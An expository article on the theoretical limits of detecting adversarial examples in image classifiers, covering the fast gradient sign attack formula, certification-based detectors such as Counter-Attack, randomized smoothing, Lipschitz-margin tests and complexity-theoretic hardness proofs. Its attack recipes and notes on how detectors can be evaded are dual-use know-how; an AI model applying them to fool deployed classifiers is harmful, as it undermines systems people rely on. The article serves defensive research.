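# Can checking a neural network's outputs detect adversarial examples? The theoretical limits of verification

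## What an adversarial example is and what it means to verify an output

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered, usually by a small amount, so that a machine-learning model answers wrongly. In the standard example, faint computed noise is added to a photograph of a panda. People still see a panda, but an image-recognition network labels the picture a gibbon with high confidence. For more than a decade, researchers have tried to train networks that resist such changes. Others leave the network unchanged and check each answer before anyone acts on it. It is unclear whether such checks can distinguish altered inputs from unaltered ones, and whether they can do so quickly enough to be useful. The answers depend largely on what "checking" means, because cryptographers, logicians and machine-learning researchers use the word differently.

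### Classifiers, distances and budgets

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. For an image, x is a list of numbers, one for each colour at each pixel. A neural network computes f in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and applies a simple non-linear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer gives one score per label, and the network returns the label with the highest score. It returns a label for any list of numbers of the right length, however odd.

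To say how far an attacker may move an input, one needs a distance, and the literature mostly uses norms of the difference between the two lists of numbers. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, the ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the ℓ1 norm adds up all the changes. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest distance the attacker may use. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, define an adversarial example for x as an input x′ with

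‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x).

The definition uses the network's own answer at x as the reference, so it assumes that this answer was right. Marro and Lombardi concede that a norm only crudely approximates human perception, but they consider it adequate when ε is small enough. They also define the decision boundary distance of x as the distance from x to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. An attack within the budget exists exactly when that distance is at most ε.

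The panda comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who attacked GoogLeNet, an image classifier, on photographs from the ImageNet collection. Their budget was 0.007 in the ℓ∞ norm, which corresponds to the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. They computed the noise η with a single formula:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

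Here J measures the network's error on input x when its weights are θ and the right label is y. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the error. The attack uses only the gradient's sign, so it moves every value by the full ε in the direction that increases the error. This takes very little computation, about as much as one step of ordinary training.

Training against such attacks has only partly helped. *VanillaBench* (July 2026) compares networks built to be robust. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures, it lists accuracies of 82–94% on unaltered images and 27–64% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, with a budget of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the ranges are 50–84% and 26–64%. The accuracies under attack are upper limits, since a stronger attack could only lower them.

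### Detectors and how to score them

A detector is a classifier with one more possible output, ⊥, which means that it refuses to answer. A separate test that flags suspect inputs is equivalent if we treat "flagged" as ⊥. A detector can fail in two ways. It can refuse an unaltered input, which is a false positive, and the false positive rate is the share of unaltered inputs it refuses. It can also miss an attack by accepting an altered input and giving it the wrong label. Most detectors have a threshold, and moving it makes one kind of failure rarer but the other more common, so neither failure rate means much alone.

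Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, combines the two in one quantity, the robust risk with detection. For an input x with true label y, drawn from the distribution D of ordinary cases, it is

R(f) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ max over x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε of 1{ f(x) ≠ y or f(x̂) ∉ {y, ⊥} } ].

The symbol 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. An input counts as a failure if the detector does not label the unaltered version correctly, or if at least one permitted alteration makes it output a wrong label. Robust accuracy with detection is 1 − R(f). Suppose a detector is given 1,000 unaltered photographs, labels 940 correctly, mislabels 20 and refuses 40. If an attacker can find, for each of 300 of the 940, an alteration within the budget that makes the detector output a wrong label, then 640 photographs do not count as failures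 and robust accuracy with detection is 64%.

The maximum in the formula makes the score strict. A detector might flag 99 of every 100 altered pictures an attack program produces and still score zero, if the one remaining version of each photograph gets through. This is appropriate for security, where the attacker chooses which version to send.

The condition on unaltered inputs prevents a detector from scoring well by refusing everything. Such a detector never gives a wrong label and never misses an attack, so it would look perfect if only missed attacks counted. Under Tramèr's definition it scores zero, because f(x) = ⊥ is not the right label for any x. The score does not penalize refusals that an attacker forces, although for a car reading road signs a refusal may be nearly as bad as an error.

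### Three claims about an output

Verifying an output can mean checking any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that the stated network produced the output, that the network gives the same answer for all nearby inputs, or that the answer is true.

The first is cryptographic proof of inference. A company that sells access to a large model could secretly serve a smaller one, and customers would have trouble noticing because they see only the output. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how the provider can prove that it ran the promised model. The provider publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. For each answer, it then rewrites the network's computation as equations over a finite field (whole numbers modulo a prime, for example) and proves that it knows intermediate values that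 satisfy all of them. It proves the matrix products with the sumcheck protocol, which reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds of random challenges and exposes a cheating prover with overwhelming probability. For non-linear functions, it shows that each pair of input and output appears in a table fixed in advance. The customer can check the proof in milliseconds to seconds.

The proof establishes that y = f(x) for the committed weights and this particular x. If x is the altered panda image, the network does output "gibbon", so the equations hold and the proof is valid. The equations do not cover neighbouring inputs or what the image actually shows. A proof of inference therefore protects the customer against a dishonest provider, but it does not detect that an adversarial example has caused the network to give a wrong answer.

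The usual complaint about these proofs is that they take too much computation. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that on a 192-core machine an earlier system, zkGPT, took 147.7 seconds to prove a response of 64 tokens (word fragments), roughly 1,560 times longer than the 94.55 milliseconds the model took to generate it. Newer systems are faster. *Sable* (2026) reports proving times per parameter and token 40 to 64 times below those of zkLLM, another earlier system, though part of the gain comes from a faster processor and Sable does not yet keep the weights secret. Xia and colleagues also list a vendor's claim of 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor, and note that it comes from a blog post without peer review. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of which governance mechanisms are ready for use, found no such product at any of the four vendors it examined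 and judged the overhead orders of magnitude too high to be commercially viable. If the vendor's figure holds up, that judgement may soon be out of date. Faster proofs would make no difference for adversarial examples, because they would still prove the same statement.

The claim of constancy is what machine-learning researchers call local robustness. A network is locally robust at x₀, for a budget ε, if

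for all x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, f(x) = f(x₀).

A certificate is a proof of this statement for one input and one radius. It differs from a proof of inference, and combining the two takes work. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sorts the research from 2017 to 2025 into verifiable training, verifiable testing and verifiable inference, all of which concern whether somebody carried out a stated computation. Letting a model's owner prove local robustness without disclosing the weights required a new protocol, which *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) introduces. Its prover handles bounds on everything the network could output across the neighbourhood, rather than a single run of the network. For networks of more than 2.9 million parameters, the prover needs 5 minutes and the verifier 10 seconds. Proofs of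 inference already cover models several thousand times larger.

One could also try to verify that the answer is true, but for most tasks nobody can state that claim mathematically. Bollig (2026) points out in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, that proving a classifier recognises dogs would require an exact mathematical definition of which pictures show a dog, and anyone who had that definition would probably not need the network. For some tasks, such as sorting or returning the largest input, a formula can define the correct answer. Robustness can also be written as a formula, even for image classifiers, which largely explains why researchers verify it although users want true answers.

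Local robustness and correctness are separate properties. A classifier that labels every picture a dog is locally robust everywhere, at any radius, but wrong about every cat. The network in the panda example labels the original photograph correctly, but it is not locally robust there at ε = 0.007 because the altered version, which it labels "gibbon", lies within that distance. It is not locally robust at the altered picture either, since the original is just as close and has a different label. A detector that rejects every input without a robustness certificate would therefore catch the altered picture, but it would also reject the original.

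### What "efficient" means

In complexity theory, a method is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. Running a network once is efficient because it consists mostly of multiplying matrices, but trying every permitted alteration of an input is not. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. If an attacker may raise or lower each number by one step or leave it alone, there are up to 3³⁰⁷² candidate pictures. That count has 1,466 digits, and doubling the number of pixels squares it. Cleverer methods need not try every candidate, so theorists ask whether any method runs in polynomial time on every network. They classify such problems by the quantifiers in the question.

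Deciding whether there exists an x′ within ε of x with f(x′) ≠ f(x) is a problem in NP, the class of problems where every yes answer has a short piece of evidence that can be checked in polynomial time. Here the evidence is x′ itself, which we can check by running the network on x′ and comparing its label with that of x. Finding x′ may still take a very long time.

A network is locally robust at x if every x′ within ε of x gets the same label as x. Deciding whether this holds is a problem in coNP. One counterexample is short proof that the network is not robust, but no comparably short proof that it is robust is known in general. A defender who wants a guarantee has to show that no counterexample exists, while an attacker only has to find one.

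Designing a robust network involves the question "Do weights θ exist such that, for all x′ within ε of x, the network gives x′ the same label as x?" This question has the form "exists, for all", which is characteristic of the class Σ₂ᵖ. Even given suitable weights, one must still check the "for all" part. Marro and Lombardi describe Σ₂ᵖ as the problems solvable in NP time with an oracle that answers any NP question in a single step. It is widely conjectured that even someone who could solve NP problems instantly would have no efficient method for the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ.

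A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it, so a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every other problem in the class. Marro and Lombardi prove that, for ReLU networks, these three questions are complete for NP, coNP and Σ₂ᵖ respectively. Because these are worst-case results, they rule out a method that is fast on every network (if the conjectures hold), but not one that is fast on a particular network.

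### The question as it stood in 2017

In a June 2017 blog post, *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot distinguished testing from verification. Testing means trying a system under several conditions and watching for defects. They used verification to mean a compelling argument that the system will not misbehave under a very broad range of conditions. A test that finds n harmful inputs shows that at least n exist, but security requires some assurance that there are at most n. Their example was a model that withstands the fast one-step attack used on the panda but fails against a slower attack based on numerical optimisation.

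Verification tools were still new when Goodfellow and Papernot wrote about them. The earliest one they cited, from 2010, handled networks with one hidden layer and fewer than a dozen hidden units. A later system scaled to ImageNet classifiers by assuming, among other things, that only some of the hidden units matter for a given input, so an attacker could exploit the others. All these tools checked that the label stays constant in a neighbourhood of a chosen point, and Goodfellow and Papernot saw two limits to this approach. First, nobody can list in advance all the points around which the label should be constant, because nobody can foresee every natural input. Second, the neighbourhoods are somewhat arbitrary. Researchers use small norm balls because people agree that everything inside them deserves one label, but the true region is presumably larger and less regular.

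Checking each answer as the network gives it eases the first of these limits, because the inputs no longer have to be predicted. But the input being checked may itself be an adversarial example, and the problem with the shape of the neighbourhood is unchanged.

Goodfellow and Papernot also wondered whether verification might be hopeless because no model will ever be both fully robust and fully accurate. The "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, holds that all supervised classification algorithms are equally accurate on new points when averaged over all possible datasets. Goodfellow and Papernot had explained in February 2017, in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, why the theorem does not settle the question. The average includes datasets in which a one-step change to the pixels really should change the label from panda to gibbon, while research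 on adversarial examples assumes that it should not. They left open whether some version of the theorem holds against adversaries. A 2016 analysis by Papernot and three colleagues pointed to a tension when data are scarce, because the defender benefits from a richer class of models, which usually takes more data to learn. Goodfellow and Papernot wrote that the attacker will win the arms race if the difficulty of predicting labels at new points gives attackers a permanent advantage, but that algorithms with real guarantees become possible if defenders have the advantage for a broad set of problems.

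## The case for certifying each answer as it is given

A defender who receives an input does not know whether anyone has altered it and has no original to compare it with. Supporters of certification argue that the defender needs neither that knowledge nor the original. If a small change moved the input across a decision boundary, an equally small change would move it back, so the altered input cannot be certified as robust to changes of that size.

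### The symmetry argument

Suppose an attacker changes an input x to x′, with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x). The defender sees only x′ and tries to certify local robustness there at radius ε. Since x lies within ε of x′ and the network gives it a different label, x is a counterexample. The robustness claim is false and cannot be proved, so certification fails and the defender refuses to answer.

The argument does not depend on how the attacker found x′ or what they know about the defence, so an adaptive attack has no advantage as long as it stays within the budget.

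The idea goes back to Wong and Kolter's *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017). They consider all the final-layer values that a network could produce under permitted alterations of an input, and enclose this set in a larger convex shape that is easier to compute with. If the same label scores highest everywhere in the shape, the input cannot be adversarial. Wong and Kolter presented this as a way to detect previously unseen adversarial examples with no false negatives. Because the shape can include values the network cannot produce, the method sometimes fails to certify an input at which the network is robust. Tramèr finds the step from certified classifier to detector already implicit in their paper, and notes that these failures make the detector reject more inputs than an exact check would.

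Certifying each input on arrival has since become routine in this literature. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes it as the standard use of a certificate. The defender applies the certificate to the input as received, altered or not, and abstains if certification fails. The paper also shows that the symmetry argument needs amending when an attacker can insert words into a text but not delete them, because further insertions cannot turn the altered text back into the original. The defender must therefore certify against deletions, to cover every text the attacker could have started from. For attacks bounded by a norm, the set of possible starting points is the same ball of radius ε.

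### An example on a line

The drawbacks of the check appear even in a network whose input is a single number. Suppose the decision boundary is at 1.0, and the network answers A below it and B above it. An unaltered input of 0.85 is correctly labeled A, and an attacker can change it by up to 0.2. The attacker moves it to 1.05, and the network answers B. The defender checks every input within 0.2 of 1.05, from 0.85 to 1.25. The network answers A for part of that range, so the check flags the input.

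The same check also flags the unaltered input at 0.85, because the range within 0.2 of it runs from 0.65 to 1.05 and the upper end has the label B. The defender thus refuses an input that the network would have labelled correctly. An input at 0.7 passes because its range ends at 0.9, but an attacker with this budget could not have pushed it over the boundary anyway.

With a budget of 0.4, the attacker can move the input from 0.85 to 1.25. Every input between 1.05 and 1.45 has the label B, so the network is locally robust at 1.25 and the defender accepts a wrong answer with a valid certificate. A check of radius 0.4 would stop this attack, but it would also widen the band in which the defender refuses every input from 0.8–1.2 to 0.6–1.4.

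The false positive rate of an exact check is therefore the share of unaltered inputs that lie within ε of the decision boundary. This rate depends on the network and the data, so a better verifier cannot lower it. Marro and Lombardi point out that the check would flag nothing if the network were locally robust on every input, and everything if it were robust on none. For this reason, they see such checks as a complement to robust training.

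A full-radius check does not raise robust accuracy with detection. An unaltered input counts towards that score only if the defender answers it correctly, which requires the network to be locally robust there at radius ε. But where the network is locally robust, no attack within ε could have changed its answer anyway. An exact check therefore leaves the score equal to the network's robust accuracy without a detector, though checking only half the radius, as Tramèr proposes, can raise it. The full-radius check still helps the defender because attacks within ε now end in refusals instead of wrong answers.

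Certifying each answer can make a network refuse many inputs it would have classified correctly. With an exact check of radius 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, even the most robust CIFAR-10 network in *VanillaBench* would answer at most 64% of unaltered images correctly. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to refused inputs and how much worse a wrong answer would be than a refusal.

### Counter-Attack

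Marro and Lombardi turned the symmetry argument into a proof-of-concept defence, Counter-Attack, in which the defender checks an input by attacking it. If a(x) is the altered input that an attack a finds when it starts from x, then Counter-Attack returns

f_CA(x) = f(x) if ‖a(x) − x‖ > ε, and ⋆ otherwise.

The symbol ⋆ marks the input as unsafe. The defender then rejects it or passes it to a slower and more robust system, possibly a person. If the attack is exact, meaning that it always finds the nearest input with a different label, then ‖a(x) − x‖ is the decision boundary distance and the formula is exactly the check on the line. A complete verifier could do the same job. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks that are certifiable by design, notes that repeated calls to such a verifier can find a certified radius by bisection, halving the upper bound on the radius with each call.

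The symmetry argument supports a guarantee against attacks of size at most ε, but Theorem 4.1 misstates the range as attacks with radius "greater than or equal to ε". The proof in the appendix deals only with altered inputs within ε of the original, and Marro and Lombardi later remark that no successful attack exists for a budget ε′ ≤ ε. The example on the line contradicts the printed wording, since an attack of size 0.4 passed a check of radius 0.2.

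With the same correction, a further result covers attacks measured in a different norm from the check. A check of radius ε in the ℓ∞ norm also stops ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks of size up to ε, because those norms are never smaller than the ℓ∞ norm. An ℓ2 check of radius ε guarantees safety only against ℓ∞ attacks of size up to ε/√n, where n is the number of input values, so the protection shrinks as n grows. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, scaled here to run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 check of radius 0.5 covers ℓ∞ changes of up to about 0.009, or 2.3/255.

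Running Counter-Attack with an exact attack means solving the ordinary attacker's NP-complete problem for each input, so the defence is NP-hard to run in the worst case. An attacker who wants to fool Counter-Attack with a larger budget ε′ has a harder task, because the altered input must have a wrong label and must also pass the check. The attacker has to answer this question:

Does an x′ within ε′ of x exist such that f(x′) ≠ f(x) and, for all x″ within ε of x′, f(x″) = f(x′)?

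The attacker's problem has the "exists, for all" form, and Marro and Lombardi prove that it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Their proof builds a ReLU network from a logical formula with two groups of yes-or-no variables. Each input value between 0 and 1 encodes one variable from each group. The half containing the value gives the variable from the first group, and the quarter within that half gives the one from the second. The attacker sets the first group by choosing x′. The check covers a neighbourhood wide enough to include both quarters, so it includes every setting of the second group. The attack succeeds exactly when some setting of the first group makes the formula false for every setting of the second. Deciding whether such a setting exists is a known Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem.

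In robust training the defender faces a Σ₂ᵖ-hard problem, so a check at the time of answering can reverse the asymmetry between attacker and defender. The defender's advantage cannot be much larger than this, because attacking any polynomial-time classifier is a problem in NP. A defence that runs in polynomial time therefore cannot be Σ₂ᵖ-hard to fool unless NP = Σ₂ᵖ.

The theorem gives a defender less protection than the complexity classes might suggest. It concerns the worst case. Marro and Lombardi expect Counter-Attack to be easy to fool in practice when ε′ is much larger than ε, because the attacker then only has to move well inside a region with another label. The defender also has to solve an NP-hard problem for every input, though most are harmless, while the attacker can pick the inputs that look easiest.

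### Checking with inexact attacks

Exact attacks are slow, so a working version of Counter-Attack would probably use something faster, and the errors that remain depend on the method.

A heuristic attack searches for a nearby counterexample. Finding one within ε proves that the network is not locally robust at that input, but the search can miss one that exists, so an adversarial example may still get through. A lower-bounding method instead proves that the decision boundary is at least some distance from the input. If that distance exceeds ε, the defender can safely accept the input. However, the method may fail to prove robustness that the network has, and the defender then refuses the input unnecessarily.

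Marro and Lombardi write that heuristic attacks produce no false positives and lower bounds produce no false negatives. They use "false positive" to mean a flagged input at which the network is locally robust. Both methods can still flag an unaltered input that lies close to a decision boundary, so the false positive rate over unaltered inputs does not fall to zero.

To measure how much heuristic attacks miss, Marro and Lombardi used networks small enough for an exact solver. They took about 2,300 test images each from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each dataset they trained nine networks, combining three architectures with three training methods. The networks had between 2,000 and 80,000 parameters. They ran six known attacks and random noise on every image and kept the nearest adversarial example they found. The exact solver, MIPVerify, then computed the true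 distance to the nearest adversarial example.

The heuristic distances were on average about 4% too long on MNIST and 2% on CIFAR-10. A faster setting of the same attacks gave similar errors of 4.7% and 2.0%. The errors were also regular enough that a straight line fitted between heuristic and true distances accounted for about 99% of the variation (an R² of about 0.99). This regularity matters more to a defender than the average error, because an attack that always overestimates by 10% is nearly as useful as an exact one once the defender corrects for it.

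The experiment took about 45,000 core-hours, including test runs, or roughly one core-hour for each pair of image and network. The faster heuristic setting took about eight hours on a single desktop machine. Heuristic checks are attractive in practice because they come close to the exact distance in a small fraction of the computing time.

These results date from 2023, and the networks were tiny even then. With standard training, the CIFAR-10 networks labelled only 48–56% of images correctly. Marro and Lombardi also left out the examples for which the solver did not reach a proven optimum (on average 12% on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10), and the heuristics may do worse on those. A more serious problem for a detector is that the measurements come from ordinary test images, whereas an attacker would search for an altered input at which the defender's attacks overestimate the distance. Good agreement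 on ordinary images does not show that such inputs are rare, and Marro and Lombardi say that the results may not carry over to other distributions or to other defended models.

### Certificates that need no search

Randomized smoothing certifies large networks without looking for counterexamples. The defender adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each copy and returns the most frequent label. The noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlap heavily, so the vote cannot change abruptly between them. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, a label that wins a share p of the vote at one input wins at least

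Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

of it anywhere within ℓ2 distance r, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.14, for example, a label that wins more than 61% of the vote keeps its majority throughout the neighbourhood. The certificate applies to the vote, not to the network underneath, and because the defender can only estimate p from a sample, it holds with high confidence and not with certainty.

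At these settings, Zargarbashi and colleagues report that smoothing certifies 70% of ImageNet images, using 2,000 runs of the network per image. A detector built on smoothing would refuse the other 30%. Their own test certifies 56% and needs one run for the certification step, or 51 including the vote that determines the label. However, it offers no guarantee for each individual input. It guarantees only that, on average over future inputs, at most a chosen share (5% in this experiment) pass the test even though an alteration has changed their label. That average assumes that the originals are typical of ordinary use, an assumption an attacker can break by choosing which originals to alter.

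Another family of certificates relies on a limit to how fast a network's scores can change. A network is L-Lipschitz if moving its input by a distance d changes its list of scores by at most L·d. Its margin at an input, q(x), is the highest score minus the second highest. In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use these two quantities to bound the margin of any adversarial example.

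Suppose the original x has the label y and the altered input x̂ has the label j. At x, the score for y exceeds the score for j by at least q(x). At x̂, the score for j exceeds the score for y by at least q(x̂). The difference between the two scores has therefore changed by at least q(x) + q(x̂), while the Lipschitz property allows it to change by at most cL‖x̂ − x‖, with c = √2 for the ℓ2 norm. Rearranged, this gives

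q(x̂) ≤ cL‖x̂ − x‖ − q(x).

An attacker with a small budget can only produce wrong answers with small margins, and those margins must be smaller still if the network was more confident about the original input. The defender does not know the margin q(x) on the original input, but it is never negative, so the defender can safely flag every input z with q(z) < cLε. For example, if L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the defender flags every input with a margin below about 0.71.

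The test is quick to compute, but it requires a valid value of L. For standard networks, the provable bounds on L are so loose that the test would flag almost everything. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran the fully certified version on SortNet, whose architecture guarantees L = 1. On CIFAR-10 it flagged every successful attack within the budget, as its certification guarantees. For pretrained networks they use two detectors that replace L with a local estimate L′. The perturbation detector estimates L′ from the input and one altered copy that the defender makes. The centroid detector also moves the input step by step towards a nearby point with a larger margin and uses the distance travelled. On the networks listed here, the centroid detector flagged between 99% and 100% of successful attacks. The false positive rates were as follows.

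| ℓ2 budget ε | Fully certified, SortNet, CIFAR-10 | Centroid detector, VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Centroid detector, ResNet-50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 29.9% | 9.4% |
| 0.3 | 31.5% | 75.8% | 23.7% |
| 0.5 | 58.5% | 93.6% | 32.8% |
| 1.0 | 95.0% | 99.7% | 53.5% |

Zhang and colleagues report that a detector using SortNet's own certified radius flags 59% of unaltered images at ε = 0.3, against 31.5% for their fully certified test. This difference does not show that certifying detection produces fewer false positives than certifying robustness. The certified radius is q(z)/(cL), so flagging inputs with a radius below ε is the same rule as flagging those with q(z) < cLε. The difference must come from how the two detectors compute their margins, constants or radii. At ε = 0.5, the fully certified detector's false positive rate is 58.5%, but the paper's discussion gives it as 35–41%,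 which is the range for the two approximate detectors.

The perturbation detector is a form of Counter-Attack. For an input z, the defender runs ten steps of a standard attack within radius ε to get z′. Let q(z′) be the margin of z's original label at z′, which is negative if the label has changed. The defender computes the estimate L′ = (q(z) − q(z′))/(cε), and the detector flags z if q(z) + q(z′) ≤ cL′ε. Since cL′ε = q(z) − q(z′), this condition reduces to q(z′) ≤ 0. The basic version therefore flags an input exactly when the defender's attack removes the original label's lead within ε. As with any heuristic check, a counterexample may still exist when the attack finds none.

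Zhang and colleagues call a detection certified if L′ is at least as large as L*, a value that makes the bound hold for that attack. On VGG16 this was true of 62–83% of successful attacks, depending on the detector and the budget. L* depends on the margin at the unaltered original, which the defender never sees, so the defender cannot tell at the time which detections are certified. An experimenter who has both versions can compute the percentage afterwards. An input that the detector accepts comes with no guarantee.

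They also tried an attacker who knows about the detectors and looks for a wrong answer with the largest possible margin. On CIFAR-10, none of these attacks got past the detectors. On ImageNet, at most 2.8% got past the perturbation detector and 0.9% past the centroid detector. The certified share fell to between 3% and 33%, although an estimate of L′ that took more computation brought it back above 67%. The attacker did not specifically search for inputs on which the defender's ten-step attack fails, so the experiment doesn't show how well the detectors would work against one who did.

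The detectors' main advantage is speed. On one V100 graphics processor, the perturbation detector takes about 0.19 seconds per ImageNet picture and the centroid detector 0.42, compared with 3.8 seconds for randomized smoothing. The false positive rate depends on the network. When Zhang and colleagues trained VGG16 on adversarial examples, the centroid detector's false positive rate at ε = 0.5 fell from 93.6% to 32.2%, and it still detected over 99% of attacks.

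They do not cover attackers who exceed the stated budget, and they focus on the ℓ2 norm. CIFAR-10 benchmarks in the ℓ∞ norm commonly allow a budget of 8/255, but the centroid detector on a normally trained VGG16 already flagged 80% of unaltered images at 1.5/255 and 90.5% at 2/255.

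## The case that verification is intractable

Even on tiny networks, the exact check took roughly a core-hour per picture. Complexity theory suggests that the problem itself is hard, though immature software may also explain the slowness. ReLU networks can represent logical formulas, so a method that checked every such network quickly and exactly would also solve problems for which computer scientists have found no fast method in more than fifty years of searching.

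### Turning a formula into a network

The standard hard problem is 3-SAT, which is NP-complete. An instance is a formula with n true-or-false variables and m clauses. Each clause joins three variables, or their negations, with "or", as in (x₁ or not x₂ or x₃). The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* how to build a ReLU network that evaluates such a formula. The construction below uses their encoding of clauses and adds a correction that their proof needed.

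The network takes one number per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The unaltered input is the point c = (½, …, ½), and the budget is ½ in the ℓ∞ norm. The attacker can therefore reach every point of the cube [0,1]ⁿ, whose 2ⁿ corners are the possible assignments. For the clause (x₁ or not x₂ or x₃), the network computes

C(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃).

At a corner where at least one of the three parts is true, the expression inside the ReLU is zero or negative, so C(x) = 1. If x₁ and x₃ are false and x₂ is true, the expression equals 1 and C(x) = 0. One more ReLU joins the m clauses:

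A(x) = ReLU(C₁(x) + … + Cₘ(x) − (m − 1)).

At a corner, A(x) is 1 if the assignment satisfies every clause and 0 otherwise.

The attacker is not confined to corners, however. At c, each part of each clause has the value ½, so the three parts add up to 3/2 and every clause counts as satisfied. This happens even for a formula that no assignment satisfies, such as the one with all eight clauses that three variables and their negations can form. The network must therefore penalise values between 0 and 1. The distance from xᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1 is

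min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ) = xᵢ − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1),

which a ReLU network can compute. Subtracting this distance for every variable gives the final output:

F(x) = A(x) − Σᵢ min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ).

Since A(x) is never more than 1 and the penalty vanishes only at corners, F reaches 1 only at a satisfying assignment.

If the formula has no satisfying assignment and each clause uses three different variables, F is at most 0 throughout the cube, well short of 1. Rounding any point x in the cube to the nearest corner gives an assignment that makes some clause false. At x, the value of that clause is at most the sum of the rounding distances of its three variables. A(x) cannot exceed the value of any clause, so it is also at most this sum. The penalty adds up the rounding distances of all n variables, so it is at least as large as A(x), and subtracting it leaves F(x) no greater than 0.

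The network classifies x as "yes" when F(x) > ½ and "no" otherwise. At c, the output is 1 − n/2, which is at most −½ because n is at least 3, so c is classified as "no". An adversarial example for c exists within the budget exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The network needs about m + 2n ReLUs, and a computer can construct it quickly. A polynomial-time method for finding adversarial examples in every ReLU network would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

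### Repairs to the proof

Katz and colleagues had seen that the inputs need to be close to 0 or 1. For a small tolerance t, they added units that compute ReLU(t − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + t) and required the result to lie between 0 and t. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed out that every x between 0 and 1 meets this requirement. At x = ½, for example, the result is 0. They replaced the expression with

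ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which is zero only at 0 and 1. Inside the cube it equals −min(x, 1 − x), the penalty used above. Katz and colleagues had meanwhile repaired this step in a longer version of their paper, in a slightly different way.

Sälzer and Lange also found a gap in the argument that the problem belongs to NP. The natural evidence for a yes answer is the adversarial example itself, but nobody had shown that its real numbers could be written with few enough digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLUs are active, meaning that they pass their input on instead of returning zero. For a fixed list, the network is linear, and a linear program can determine in polynomial time whether any permitted input fits the list and produces the wrong answer.

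The theorem in *Reluplex* concerns arbitrary linear conditions on a network's inputs and outputs. Marro and Lombardi proved that deciding whether an adversarial example exists is also NP-complete, again using the cube around (½, …, ½). They avoid the problem of long numbers by assuming that every input fits in a fixed number of bits, as it does in an image file. Their network rounds each input to 0 or 1 with a steep ramp made of two ReLUs, and a special rule fixes its answer at the centre.

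### Certificates and approximate distances

The same network is locally robust at c, with radius ½, exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Deciding local robustness is therefore coNP-complete, so a complete verifier that ran in polynomial time on every ReLU network would imply P = NP.

Proofs of local robustness may be long as well as slow to find. If every true claim of local robustness had a short proof that a computer could check quickly, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Unless the two classes are equal, for some networks even a provider with unlimited time to search could not give its customers such a proof.

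Unless P = NP, a polynomial-time verifier that never certifies wrongly must fail to certify some inputs at which the network is robust. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) showed that, under the same condition, such a verifier also can't guarantee that its lower bound on the ℓ1 distance to the decision boundary is always at least a fixed fraction, such as a tenth, of the true value. They proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can approximate this distance within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n for every network with n neurons, where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2.

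The proof starts from set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest sets that together contain every element. The network has one input per set, and the unaltered input is all zeros. Raising an input from 0 to 1 selects its set and adds 1 to the ℓ1 distance. In a simpler version with inputs of 0 or 1, the clause formula checks whether each element is in a chosen set, and a joining ReLU checks that all elements are covered. The distance to the nearest adversarial example is then the size of the smallest cover. With real-valued inputs, an attacker could select fractions of sets, so in the full proof a set counts only when its input exceeds 1 − 1/d, where d is the number of sets. Set cover is hard to approximate within a logarithmic factor, so the distance to the nearest adversarial example is too.

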